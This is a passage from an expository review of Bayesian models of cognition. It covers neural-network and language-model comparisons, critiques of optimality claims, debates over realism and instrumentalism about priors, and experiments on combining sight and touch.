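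They compared this network with the Bayesian model and with networks that had gone through only one of the two stages. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities it gave to people's actual answers. Numbers closer to zero are better. The totals depend on the number of answers, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Bayesian model | Network trained on Bayesian model only | Network trained on people only | Network trained on both |
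|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | −31,332.6 | −31,435.7 | −31,465.2 | −28,157.9 |
| Logical rules | −79,023.3 | −77,249.9 | −106,926.3 | −69,423.8 |
| Three-feature categories | −5,554.4 | −5,601.1 | −5,924.7 | −5,260.8 |
| Made-up instructions | Not calculated | −466.4 | −1,653.6 | −343.6 |

In the number game, the researchers trained the network on people's answers to 178 sets of numbers and tested it on 51 others. After the first stage of training, before the network had seen any human answers, its predictions for those 51 sets correlated at 0.997 with the Bayesian model's. The Bayesian model's correlation with people's answers was 0.66, and the second stage raised the network's to 0.81. A network trained only on people's answers reached just 0.54, but its typical error was smaller than the Bayesian model's (0.22 compared with 0.30), which suggests that the Bayesian model's probabilities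 were often too extreme.

The network may have done better partly because Lake and colleagues had fitted it, but not the Bayesian model, to human data. To check this, they refitted the Bayesian model to the same 178 sets. Giving each hypothesis its own adjustable prior made the log-likelihood slightly worse, at −31,419.3. Making the likelihoods adjustable too raised it to −28,736.7 and the correlation to 0.78. That is about 82% of the network's improvement. But this version has 518,569 adjustable parameters, and the hypothesis "multiples of six" can now give any probability to any number. The model still averages over hypotheses, but it no longer has to follow the size principle. The original model's main fault therefore seems to be its assumptions about what each hypothesis predicts, not its priors.

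For example, given the numbers 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigns multiples of six a posterior of 0.53 and even numbers 0.05. There are only 16 multiples of six up to 100, compared with 50 even numbers, so the size principle favours multiples of six by (50/16)², or about 10 to 1. People mostly missed the multiples of six or found them unconvincing. After the network was trained on human answers, its predictions were best described by a weight of 0.46 on even numbers, with some weight on multiples of six and on numbers ending in 6. The Bayesian model rules out numbers ending in 6 because 78 ends in 8.

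The second task used 108 rules, such as "the largest blue object in the set". Participants saw 25 groups of objects for each rule and judged which objects it applied to, with feedback after each group. They were right 78% of the time. Training on human answers shifted the network towards simpler rules, so it became more likely to accept a blue object that was not the largest. Most of the test used new sequences of objects for rules already in the training data, but training on human answers also improved predictions for 11 rules that were not in that data.

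For the third task, 48 people aged 18 to 21 and 48 aged 60 to 87 sorted objects that differed in shape, colour and size. The Bayesian model, by Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, treats categories as logical rules. Lake and colleagues gave the network the age group it was predicting, and it reproduced the younger group's advantage, although it was more accurate than either group. A network trained on a study that other researchers had run six years earlier predicted these participants almost as well.

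In the last task, 23 people learned made-up words that stood for sequences of coloured circles, then combined them in new ways. They followed the rules in 81% of their answers. Treating every word as a single circle accounted for 24% of their errors. This mistake accounted for 10% of the network's errors at first and 44% after training on answers from only 166 other people, so the training made the bias stronger in the network than in people.

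Lake and colleagues warn against reading the two stages as a theory of development in which children begin as nearly ideal Bayesians and later pick up adult biases. A model of development would have to start with plausible innate abilities and learn from recordings of what children experience, such as video from head-mounted cameras.

### Does a network that predicts behaviour explain it?

The same question arises on a larger scale with Centaur, a large language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on data from many psychology experiments. One model can predict behaviour in all these tasks, and like a person, it draws on extensive background knowledge in each one. But nobody designed its original training data for these experiments, so it is hard to tell why its predictions succeed.

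Critics argue that Centaur relies on shortcuts. When it predicts a participant's next answer, its input includes that participant's earlier answers. If someone repeats their previous answer 80% of the time, a model can be right 80% of the time by always predicting a repeat, without using any information about the task. Researchers could test for this by changing the instructions or the rewards and checking whether the model's predictions change as people's answers do.

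In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that a good fit is not enough to make a model an explanation, because two systems can give the same answers by different methods. They suggest comparing several models to find which features the fit requires, and focusing on cases where theories disagree. They also think a model is more convincing if it accounts for many related findings, and give Centaur as an example of broad coverage. Breadth makes a lucky fit less likely, but it does little to rule out a shortcut that works in most experiments, such as copying the last answer.

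Lake and colleagues' networks avoid much of this problem. They do not receive a participant's earlier answers, except for those about other objects in the same group in the logical-rules task. Comparisons between differently trained networks also show that both stages of training matter. But the researchers describe the effects of training on human data mostly in terms of the original Bayesian hypotheses, so they could miss a new kind of hypothesis or a different way of reasoning.

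The network also does not explain why people overlook the multiples of six. Perhaps people can see from their last digits that 66 and 78 are even, but have to do some arithmetic to notice that both are divisible by six. In that case, people would overlook the hypothesis because it doesn't come to mind, and a sampling model might explain that. The network does show that people's answers contain a regular pattern that the Bayesian model misses and that a better explanation would need to account for.

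### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Large language models learn mainly by predicting text, so it is an open question how closely they follow Bayes' rule when they reason about something hidden. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The hidden variable is how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

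Without special training, Gemma 2, a fairly small model from 2024, agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations about a third of the time, no better than chance. Training it on the users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training it on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%, even though those recommendations were sometimes wrong. This is likely because the assistant's recommendations depend only on the evidence so far, while a user's true choice in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred. The order of the evidence did not significantly affect either trained model, though it does affect people who judge causes from cases they see one at a time.

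Tsvilodub and colleagues could also estimate the Bayesian assistant's beliefs about the user from activity in the models' middle layers, more accurately in the model trained on the assistant's recommendations. Altering that activity changed this model's recommendations to some extent. When they transferred its internal beliefs to the model trained on true choices, the recipient agreed with the assistant more often, but still less often than the model that supplied the beliefs. The model trained on true choices therefore differed both in what it had inferred about the user and in how it used those inferences to choose a flight.

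## Whether the models can be tested and what optimality explains

The refitted Bayesian model of the number game came close to matching Lake and colleagues' neural network, but a model with more than half a million adjustable parameters could fit almost anything. Between 2011 and 2015, several critics argued that ordinary Bayesian models have the same problem to a lesser degree, and that researchers were wrong to treat a good fit as evidence that people reason optimally.

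### An illusion of speed

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that modellers can change the prior, the likelihood or the utilities (how good or bad each outcome is for the person) until the model fits whatever people did. One of their main cases is a visual illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when they contrast less with their background, which may be why drivers speed up in fog.

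In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained the illusion with two assumptions. People expect things to move slowly, and low contrast makes the visual evidence less reliable, so the expectation has more influence. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, and that the eye's measurement has a typical error of n. The best estimate is then

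perceived speed = measured speed × 10² / (10² + n²)

If the measured speed is 10 and n is 5, the object seems to move at a speed of 8. If low contrast raises n to 10, it seems to move at 5.

Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the slow prior and said only that it was enough to explain much of the data. To match people's judgments numerically, they also added a function that converts the contrast on the screen into perceived contrast. Bowers and Davis could find no justification for this function except that it improved the fit.

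In 2006 and 2007, other researchers reported that low contrast can make fast objects seem faster, the opposite of the original illusion. Alan Stocker and Simoncelli wrote that their own Bayesian model of speed perception could fit such a result if the prior rose again at high speeds. They gave no independent reason to expect people to have such a prior.

Utilities can be just as flexible. Professional goalkeepers usually jump before a penalty kick, although they save more if they wait to see where the ball is going. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues proposed that goalkeepers are still acting optimally, because they feel worse about conceding a goal if they did not jump. This may well be true, but if goalkeepers had waited, a researcher could have called that optimal too by assuming they care only about saves.

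Oaksford and Chater's model of the four cards has a similar difficulty. It needs the properties in a rule to be rare, but Walter Schroyens and Walter Schaeken analysed 65 experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion follows from an "if–then" statement, and the model fits those data only if the properties are fairly common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat the statement as a conjecture when they test it and as an assertion when they reason from it. The distinction is sensible, but they drew it in response to the data.

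### Models and frameworks

In their reply, Griffiths and colleagues argue that an experiment can refute a model, because a model makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon. No single experiment can refute a theoretical framework, such as connectionism or the germ theory of disease, because a framework is a set of tools for building models. Scientists keep a framework while its models make new predictions that turn out to be right, and they abandon it if the models need constant patching. On this view, the results with fast objects refuted a prior that falls steadily with speed, not the Bayesian framework.

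Griffiths and colleagues also think that Bayesian models seem more flexible only because their assumptions are easier to see. Connectionist models of reading, for example, often make a word's starting activation proportional to the logarithm of its frequency, simply because people's reading times follow that pattern. In Dennis Norris's Bayesian model of reading, frequency matters because common words have higher prior probabilities.

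In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis answer that they had objected to claims that Bayesian models have fewer adjustable parts than other models, and had never said that Bayesian models have more. Norris had also written that the prior could include other influences, such as the age at which people learn a word. Bowers and Davis agree that productivity is the right test of a framework, but they say that applying it means comparing Bayesian models with serious rivals, which researchers rarely do.

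Neither side counted how often researchers make such comparisons. Griffiths and colleagues list several, including a study of visual search that tested Bayesian models against seven alternatives. Their distinction between models and frameworks is sound, but it limits what a good fit can show. If a researcher chose the prior after seeing the data, the fit is weak evidence for both the prior and the framework. A successful new prediction, such as the one that children would generalize a word differently depending on who chose the examples, is much better evidence for both.

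### Can behaviour reveal the prior?

Part of this dispute can be settled mathematically. Suppose a doctor puts the probability of a disease at 0.80 after a positive test and 0.10 after a negative one. Doctors with quite different beliefs about the disease and the test could arrive at the same two probabilities.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of the disease | 0.20 | 0.50 |
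| Chance of a positive test if the patient is ill | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Chance of a positive test if the patient is healthy | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Posterior after a positive test | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Posterior after a negative test | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A prior always equals the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how often the person expects each result. From the two answers, we can therefore infer only that the doctor's prior is between 0.10 and 0.80, because every value in that range fits some set of likelihoods. Asking for the probability before the test removes the ambiguity. Experimenters can also set the prior themselves, as they did by controlling how many pencils contained "super lead".

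Choices are more ambiguous evidence of belief than stated probabilities, because choices also depend on utilities. Someone who carries an umbrella may think that rain is likely or may hate getting wet. A 20% chance of losing 5 has the same expected value as a 50% chance of losing 2, so the same choice could reflect either combination of probability and utility.

In perception, researchers can learn more by having a person judge the same stimulus repeatedly and measuring how much the judgments vary. If an object moving at 10 looks on average as if it is moving at 8, the prior could have a standard deviation of 10 and the measurement a typical error of 5, or the figures could be 20 and 10. The person's repeated judgments would have a standard deviation of 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. In 2014 Luigi Acerbi, Wei Ji Ma and Sethu Vijayakumar developed a general method for checking whether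 an experiment can separate the parts of a Bayesian model. They found that experiments on speed can recover a slow prior fairly reliably, while for judgments of time intervals, recovering the prior depends heavily on the experiment's design. So the slow prior is less arbitrary than it first seemed. Finding out whether it suits the speeds that people actually encounter requires measuring those speeds separately.

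The predictions about movies and poems show what can happen without such checks. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, object to Griffiths and Tenenbaum's assumption that one is equally likely to hear about a movie at any point in its earnings, up to the final total, because movies earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* made $158 million in its first three days, so nobody heard that it had made $10 million.

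A more general likelihood shows how much this matters. If the chance of hearing about a movie at t is proportional to tᵏ/T^(k+1), the best prediction is

t × 2^(1/(γ+k))

When k is zero, this is Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model, in which movies have on average made half their total when people hear about them. When k is 0.5, they have made 60% of it. In that case, with the real γ of 1.7, the best guess for a movie that has made $40 million falls from $60 million to $55 million, so the students' predictions were too high. But the students could have been reasoning perfectly from a γ of 1.2, overestimating how common huge hits are. We can't tell from their answers which of these possibilities is true, because the prediction depends only on the sum of γ and k.

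For poems, Marcus and Davis looked at an online collection of favourite passages. Most were the first or last lines of a poem, and last lines were about twice as common as first lines. Someone who knew this and heard that line 5 was a friend's favourite should guess that the poem has five lines. Marcus and Davis also point out that plotting total length makes the model look better than it is, because anyone can tell that a poem with a line 5 has at least five lines. When they plotted the number of lines still to come, the students' answers clearly differed from the model's.

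These objections seriously weaken the claim that the students' predictions were optimal. They do less damage to the claim that people's predictions follow different patterns for different quantities, since a more accurate likelihood for movies would not explain why people predict life spans so differently.

### Choosing the task and the decision rule

Marcus and Davis also suspect that researchers mostly report the tasks on which people do well. People's judgments about towers of blocks fit a noisy physics engine, but their judgments about balance beams do not. Many people also think that a rock swung on a string will follow a curved path after the string is released. Marcus and Davis list similar pairs of findings in memory, word learning, social judgment and other areas.

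The list shows that people do well on some tasks and badly on others in the same area, so success on one task should not be generalized to the whole area. It does not show how many failures Bayesian researchers left unpublished. Marcus and Davis selected their examples too, so a fair estimate would require a set of tasks fixed in advance.

Their best case concerns the decision rule, the part of a model that turns beliefs into answers. In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published an experiment on how people use words to pick out objects. One example had three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Some participants imagined referring to the blue circle and divided $100 between the words "blue" and "circle" according to how likely they were to use each. Others imagined hearing "blue" and divided $100 between the objects.

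In the model, speakers choose a word with probability proportional to its specificity. "Circle" fits one object, so its specificity is 1, and "blue" fits two, so its specificity is 1/2. A speaker who means the blue circle should therefore say "circle" two thirds of the time, and participants put 67% of their money on that word. Listeners in the model use Bayes' rule to infer from the word which object the speaker means. Their prior came from another group of participants, who imagined hearing a word they did not know.

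The model's predictions for listeners were almost perfect. But Marcus and Davis show that other decision rules, which they consider at least as reasonable, would have led to very different predictions.

| Decision rule | Bet on the blue square | Bet on the blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers choose words in proportion to specificity, and listeners bet in proportion to probability | $43 | $57 |
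| Speakers always choose the most specific word | $100 | $0 |
| Speakers choose in proportion to specificity, and listeners bet everything on the likeliest object | $0 | $100 |

In the second row, anyone who meant the circle would have said "circle", so "blue" must refer to the square. Under standard decision theory, a person should choose the best option every time, so the model that fits is not the optimal one. Marcus and Davis also think the betting question discouraged all-or-nothing answers. They suspect that if participants had only had to choose a word for the blue circle, everyone would have said "circle".

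Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*, reply that they had used the same decision rule, softmax, throughout their research on communication. It chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × utility). If a word's utility is the logarithm of its specificity, the rule becomes specificity to the power β. Speakers then say "circle" two thirds of the time when β is 1, four fifths of the time when it is 2, and always when it is very large. The first two rows of the table are therefore two ends of one scale. The predicted bets of listeners are quite sensitive to β, since a β of 2 for speakers would reduce the predicted bet on the circle from $57 to about $44.

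Marcus and Davis, in *Still searching for principles*, concede that the decision rule was consistent within this line of research, but they object that nothing determines the rule for a new task. In one study of how people predict the path of a bouncing ball, the model always chooses the most probable outcome, while the model in another study of a very similar task uses two softmax rules, with four parameters fitted to the data. Marcus and Davis also counted the hypotheses that infants might consider in an experiment with squeaky toys. The published model had four, but they found 43 that seemed about equally plausible and could be combined into more than 7,500 models.

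The 7,500 models may be less of a problem than they seem, because the choice among them hardly matters if most predict the same difference between the experiment's conditions. But the published model's success is weak evidence if the predictions differ. Researchers can check this by running the alternatives, and reporting how the predictions vary would answer the objection better than defending one choice of hypotheses.

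### Explaining behaviour without a mechanism

In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected to what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, the attempt to explain behaviour entirely from the task and the environment. They compared it with behaviourism, which had also tried to do psychology without describing what happens inside the head. They recommended Bayesian Enlightenment instead, in which researchers treat the hypothesis space, the prior and the method of approximation as claims about the mind and test them against alternatives.

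In the number game, for example, the model's 5,083 hypotheses might be a list of concepts that people consider, or they might just be convenient for the modeller. If the list is a claim about people, then people's failure to notice the multiples of six is evidence against it, but if it is only a convenience, it is unclear what we can learn about people from the model's success.

According to Bowers and Davis, six leading Bayesian researchers replied that Fundamentalism was "purely a construct" of Jones and Love's imagination. The position did exist, but it was uncommon, as Bowers and Davis agree. Anderson had written that a rational theory "focuses us on what is outside the head rather than what is inside". In 2001 Javier Movellan and Jonathan Nelson suggested setting aside endless debates about the mind's structure, such as whether it works serially or in parallel. By 2011, Tenenbaum and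 colleagues were describing efforts to extend Bayesian models to the algorithmic and implementation levels.

Bowers and Davis criticized a different view, which they called theoretical Bayesianism, that the mind itself carries out something like Bayesian inference. It stores priors, estimates likelihoods, multiplies the two, and does the same for at least some alternative hypotheses. Griffiths and colleagues doubt that anyone is committed to all of this. The exemplar models of Shi and colleagues, for example, approximate Bayesian inference without representing a prior or a likelihood as such. In Marr's comparison with bird flight, Griffiths and colleagues would even expect a correct account of the muscles to predict a bird's movements better than aerodynamics does, because a theory of the ideal solution leaves out the errors the mechanism introduces.

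This reply protects Bayesian models from many objections, but it also makes them less informative. Bowers and Davis ask what the ideal solution adds if the mechanism need not be Bayesian. Any system that learns from experience will behave somewhat like the ideal, and researchers were already building models of such systems. Bowers and Davis would be impressed by a counterintuitive prediction that other models miss. Xu and Tenenbaum's finding that it matters who chose the examples comes close, although the effect was weaker in later replications.

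Griffiths and colleagues give another reason for starting with the ideal solution. People have to answer many related questions, and using a separate rule of thumb for each could produce contradictions. Someone might use one rule to judge that Berlin is larger than Hamburg because it is a capital, and another to conclude that capitals are usually smaller than other cities. The laws of probability specify which degrees of belief are compatible. This is a good argument for some model of the world shared across questions. Its support for probability theory as a description of people is less clear, because they sometimes rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone.

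### What "optimal" means

People are more willing to accept a medical treatment if they hear that 80% of patients survive for five years than if they hear that 20% die within five years, although the two statements are equivalent. Craig McKenzie suggested that this apparently irrational difference is sensible in everyday life, where doctors tend to describe a treatment positively when they think well of it, and that participants bring the habit of using such cues to the laboratory.

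Bowers and Davis distinguish this kind of explanation, in which behaviour is optimal given certain assumptions, from the simpler claim that people are optimal. They compare it to evolutionary explanations of puzzling behaviour and argue that someone can nearly always find assumptions that make the behaviour optimal. Griffiths and colleagues reply that behaviour can only be optimal relative to some assumptions, so every Bayesian explanation is of this kind. The model's main claims are about the problem that people are solving, and researchers can test those claims. For example, McKenzie's account implies that wording should have less effect if participants know that a coin toss determined it.

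Griffiths and colleagues add that not even the most fervent Bayesian thinks people are optimal. This claim is hard to reconcile with titles such as *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*. Frank (2013), replying to a critic of his models of rule learning, acknowledges that many people regard claims of optimality as unfalsifiable because modellers rarely specify the problem and the assumptions independently. He notes that modellers' attitudes vary and that many have changed their views as research on mental processes has grown.

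### The argument from probability matching

Frederick Eberhardt and David Danks raised a deeper problem in 2011. Bayesian models owe much of their appeal to the idea that Bayesian inference is rational, and Eberhardt and Danks argued that the usual evidence for the models conflicts with the usual reasons for believing this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The standard arguments show that people whose beliefs violate the laws of probability, or who do not update them by Bayes' rule, will make choices that leave them worse off.
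2. These arguments assume that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility according to their beliefs.
3. In many experiments that researchers count as support for Bayesian models, people instead choose each option about as often as its posterior probability.
4. The standard arguments therefore do not show that the people in these experiments are rational.

To see how the first two premises work, suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get $1 back. But they lose money only because they accept every bet that looks fair to them. A longer version of the argument, about people who change their beliefs in ways that break Bayes' rule, makes the same assumption.

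Now suppose the posterior probability of rain is 0.7 and a person can win $10 by predicting the weather correctly. Someone who always predicts rain wins $7 on average, and someone who predicts rain 70% of the time wins $5.80. The second person would win $6.60 if they overestimated the probability of rain as 0.9 and predicted rain 90% of the time. Bayes' rule does not lead to the best results for people who match probabilities, so the usual justification for it does not apply to them.

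One possible reply is that each person does choose the likeliest option, and the group matches the posterior only because people have different priors. This can work only if the priors vary in exactly the right way. For the group to match the posterior whatever the evidence, half of all people would need prior odds between one third of the typical value and three times that value, with the rest spread out according to a logistic distribution. Researchers could test this. Such people would also give the same answer if asked again, whereas Vul and Pashler found that people's repeated guesses differ.

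The better-known reply is that people draw one sample from the posterior because more thought isn't worth the time. This makes matching sensible, but it does not fully explain why the sample should come from the posterior, because sampling from an exaggerated version of it would be more accurate. If two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, squaring and rescaling them raises the 0.7 to about 0.84, and a person who samples from the new distribution is right 64% of the time instead of 58%. Someone who improves a guess by Markov chain Monte Carlo could exaggerate the posterior by being less willing to switch to a worse hypothesis. But they would also find it harder to leave a bad first guess, so whether the exaggeration is worthwhile depends on how much time they have. Resource-rational analysis can handle this trade-off, but the best strategy will not always be to sample from the exact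 posterior.

Eberhardt and Danks anticipated that Bayesians might relax their standard of rationality. In a passage that *Bayes and Marr and conceptual motivation* (2015) quotes, they replied that a weaker standard would no longer single out the Bayesian model, and concluded that the field needs a new account of rationality for either inference or decisions. The calculation above supports them on this point, but it does not count against the descriptive claim. As Griffiths and colleagues point out, people in many experiments match the posterior, not just how often each option has been rewarded, and a mechanism that does this has to approximate Bayesian inference somehow.

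### Setting optimality aside

If a match between people's judgments and the posterior is good evidence about how they infer things but poor evidence that they are rational, it makes sense to separate the two claims, as Sean Tauber, Daniel Navarro, Amy Perfors and Mark Steyvers proposed in 2017. They distinguish optimal Bayesian models, which provide a standard for judging people, from descriptive ones, which use the same mathematics to express a psychological theory. A descriptive model represents what people believe and how they combine those beliefs with evidence. Its priors can be wrong about the world, and researchers can estimate them from behaviour like any other psychological quantity.

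Tauber and Steyvers's earlier study of everyday predictions shows the difference between optimal and descriptive models. An optimal model uses the distribution of pharaohs' reigns from historical records, so the students' long predictions count as errors. With a descriptive model, researchers can use those predictions to infer what the students believed about pharaohs. The descriptive model also applies to predictions about life spans in 2075, where the question of optimality does not arise.

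A descriptive model can also fail. A power-law prior implies predictions that are a constant multiple of the observed values, while an Erlang prior implies predictions that are a constant amount above them. If someone's predictions follow neither pattern, changing the one adjustable parameter in each prior will not make either prior fit. Researchers can also fit the model to some answers and test how well it predicts the rest, and they can use the Bayesian Occam's razor to penalize models that would have fitted almost any set of answers.

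This approach makes no claim about rationality, so it avoids Eberhardt and Danks's objection. The identifiability problem remains, because someone who fits the movie predictions this way still cannot separate γ from k without asking another question, such as how much a typical movie makes. The approach also does not explain why people have the priors they do, and that explanation was the original attraction of rational analysis. To explain the priors, a researcher has to compare the estimated beliefs with the environment, which requires separate evidence.

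### How practice has changed

Later research has made the most progress on the objection about mechanisms. Sampling models make predictions about response times, the effects of the order of evidence, and individual variation, and many researchers now treat the mind's limits as part of the theory. Bhui, Lai and Gershman's *Resource-rational decision making* reviews work that explains random choices, and a tendency to repeat earlier ones, as optimal given limits on information processing. This approach drops the claim that people find the ideal solution, but it lets modellers adjust the limits, as well as their other assumptions, to fit the data.

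Researchers have also begun to measure priors that they used to assume. Yeung and Griffiths used iterated learning to test the proposal that people expect causes to be few and strong. Half of the proposal failed, as one would hope if the models are testable. Comparisons with serious rivals have become more demanding too. Lake and colleagues, for example, tested Bayesian models and neural networks on answers that neither had seen.

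The choice of decision rule has changed less. Modellers can estimate how consistently people pick the best option, but they have no general principle for choosing the rule before they see the data. The suspicion about selective reporting also remains hard to settle. Testing one model on a large collection of existing experiments, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur, leaves less room to choose favourable tasks, but researchers cannot test most Bayesian models this way because they have to write a new hypothesis space for each experiment.

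## Whether minds and brains represent probabilities

Tauber and Steyvers inferred from students' predictions that the students expected men in 2075 to live to 105 on average. It is an open question whether anything in a student's head corresponds to a prior with that average. Realists about a Bayesian model think its priors, likelihoods and updates correspond to mental or neural states and processes. Instrumentalists think the model only describes or predicts behaviour, and that people act as if they had a prior.

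### Realism about part of a model

A researcher can be a realist about some parts of a model and not others. Danks (2013), in *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints*, illustrates this with Rescorla and Wagner's theory of associative learning. Suppose an animal associates food with a light at a strength of 0.5 and with a tone at 0.2. When the light and tone come on together, the model adds the strengths and predicts food at 0.7. If food arrives, which counts as 1, the error is 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, both strengths rise by 0.03. According to Danks, most psychologists think the brain really stores the strengths but treat the prediction of 0.7 as a mere step in the calculation.

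Realism about a representation and realism about a process lead to different predictions. If a child really stores the belief that blickets are rare, that belief should affect other tasks, such as choosing which block to try first. If a child really uses a certain procedure to learn about dogs, the child should use the same procedure to learn about cats. In *Unifying the Mind* (2014), Danks argues that graphs, including causal ones, are real mental structures that several kinds of thinking share, but he is largely agnostic about the processes that use them.

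Alison Gopnik is a realist about both causal models and Bayesian inference. In *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, a reply to Jones and Love, she proposes that children have causal models of the world and that Bayesian inference is one mechanism by which they learn them. She regards this as an ordinary psychological hypothesis and denies that only theories of memory or neurons describe mechanisms. She can explain why pressing ctrl-S saves a file by saying that ctrl-S is the save command, without mentioning the computer's wiring. This comparison shows that a good explanation can be abstract. But the save command is part of the software, and an instrumentalist doubts that priors are part of the mind in the same way.

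The philosophers Williams and Drayson argue in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* that whether a model describes a mechanism is independent of whether it is realist or instrumentalist. Many philosophers assume that a functional model, which relates only inputs to outputs, must be instrumentalist and that a model of the mechanism must be realist. Physicists use ideal gases and frictionless planes in explanations that a realist can accept, so a model of an ideal reasoner could also tell us something true about the mind. Someone can also describe neurons as making inferences and mean it only as a figure of speech.

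They are right that leaving out a mechanism is different from denying that there is one. But their realism also covers a brain that carries out Bayesian inference without explicitly encoding any probabilities, so whether brains encode probabilities is a narrower question.

### Combining sight and touch

The strongest evidence for realism comes from perception, where experimenters can control how reliable each piece of evidence is. Someone who holds an object while looking at it has two estimates of its size. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* gives the standard formula for combining them when both are right on average and their errors are independent and follow bell curves:

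best estimate = w × seen size + (1 − w) × felt size

w = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²)

Here σ_V and σ_H are the standard deviations of the errors in vision and touch. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if all sizes are equally probable beforehand. If touch has twice the standard deviation of vision, w is 1/(1 + 1/4), so vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. The combined estimate has a standard deviation about 11% smaller than that of vision alone.

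Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested this with a virtual ridge about 55 mm high. Participants saw it on a three-dimensional display and felt it through devices that pushed back against their fingers. On each trial, they said which of two ridges was taller. The researchers first measured the precision of each sense separately, testing vision at four noise levels. With no noise, vision was roughly twice as precise as touch, and with the most noise it was roughly half as precise. The weight on vision should therefore fall from about 0.8 to about 0.2.

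Ernst and Banks measured the weights by making the seen and felt heights of a ridge differ slightly. If a ridge looks 58 mm high and feels 52 mm high, it should seem as tall as an ordinary ridge of 56.8 mm when vision has a weight of 0.8, and of 53.2 mm when vision has a weight of 0.2. Vision's weight fell as visual noise increased, much as the formula predicted. Judgments made with both senses were also about as precise as predicted.

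The result for precision matters because a simpler strategy can also produce the right weights. Suppose vision has a standard deviation of 1 and touch has a standard deviation of 2. Someone who relied on vision alone in 80% of trials and on touch alone in the other 20% would match the formula on average, but their errors would have a standard deviation of 1.26, which is worse than using vision every time.

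Changing the reliability of a sense from trial to trial is a harder test than fitting a model to data from one condition. If vision were always twice as precise as touch, giving it a fixed weight of 0.8 would look optimal. No fixed weight works when the noise changes unpredictably, so the brain must have some measure of how good the current image is. The researchers also derived their predictions from separate measurements of each sense, so they could not adjust a prior or likelihood afterwards.

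People can quickly adjust how much weight they give each sensory cue. In *Learning new perceptual skills* (2026), people judged depth partly from the differences between the images in their two eyes. When the researchers added noise to those differences, people immediately relied on them less, whether the other cue was the familiar one of size or a sound they had only just learned to use. They could not have learned the right weights for the new pair of cues from long experience. However, they could have been following a simple rule of relying less on anything that looks noisy.

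In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (2025), 30 people briefly learned a new visual cue to an object's weight. Their judgements were no more precise with both this cue and touch than with the better of the two alone. People given a familiar visual cue did benefit from having both, though less than the formula for optimal combination predicts. Being able to use each of two cues is evidently not enough for the brain to combine them optimally.

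### Priors that change with experience

In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Rescorla defends realism about the more successful Bayesian models. He argues that we believe in subatomic particles because theories that include them explain so much, and that we should believe in priors for the same reason.

One of his examples is an experiment by Kaushik Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2018), in which people moved through a virtual landscape to a place they could no longer see. They usually went too far. The traditional explanation was that people keep a running total of their movement, which loses a little as they go. The Bayesian explanation is that they expect to be moving slowly, so they underestimate how far they have come. This expectation should matter more when the visual evidence is poor, as in the illusion of speed at low contrast. The traditional model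 does not predict this effect. People overshot by more when the researchers removed some of the visual detail that showed them how fast they were moving.

Rescorla also relies on the fact that people's apparent priors change to match what they encounter. In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had people reach for a target without seeing their hand, except for a brief signal of its position halfway, which the experimenters shifted sideways by a random amount. People learned how the shifts were distributed and used this to correct their movements. In another study, by Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer, people travelled a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Their answers drifted towards the average distance in that session, as they should if the prior had moved there. People got no feedback after a few practice trials, so they could not simply have learned which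 answers earned rewards.

A realist can explain these changes as changes in the prior. An instrumentalist can describe the new behaviour but, according to Rescorla, has no principled explanation of why it changes in this direction. The philosopher Ned Block replies that whatever imitates the effect of a prior might also imitate the effect of changing it. Rescorla accepts that this is possible but asks for an actual model that explains the data equally well.

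It is easy to describe such a model for the drift towards the average. Suppose the distances in a session have averaged 10 metres and a person has just travelled 14. A mechanism that gives the new distance three times the weight of the running average will produce an answer of 13. It stores one number, not a distribution over distances. But a mechanism with fixed weights would not explain why people rely more on expectation when the evidence is poor. To do that, it would also need some measure of reliability, and the dispute would then be partly about how much a system must store before it counts as representing probabilities.

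Block also cites an experiment with pea plants whose roots were divided between two pots. Both pots had the same average nutrient level, but the level was steady in one and variable in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the steady pot, and when it was low, they grew more in the variable one. This is sensible risk-taking by an organism without a nervous system. Rescorla replies that the plants are only sensitive to the actual variation in nutrients. Nobody has proposed a prior or a likelihood for them, let alone shown that one would explain anything else about their growth. This is a good answer for pea plants, but a neural network trained on a Bayesian model's problems is a harder case for realists, because it can give nearly the same answers as the model without calculating a posterior for each hypothesis.

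### How neurons could encode uncertainty

If brains represent probabilities, they can't store a separate number for every possible height of a ridge. Neuroscientists have proposed two main kinds of more compact code.

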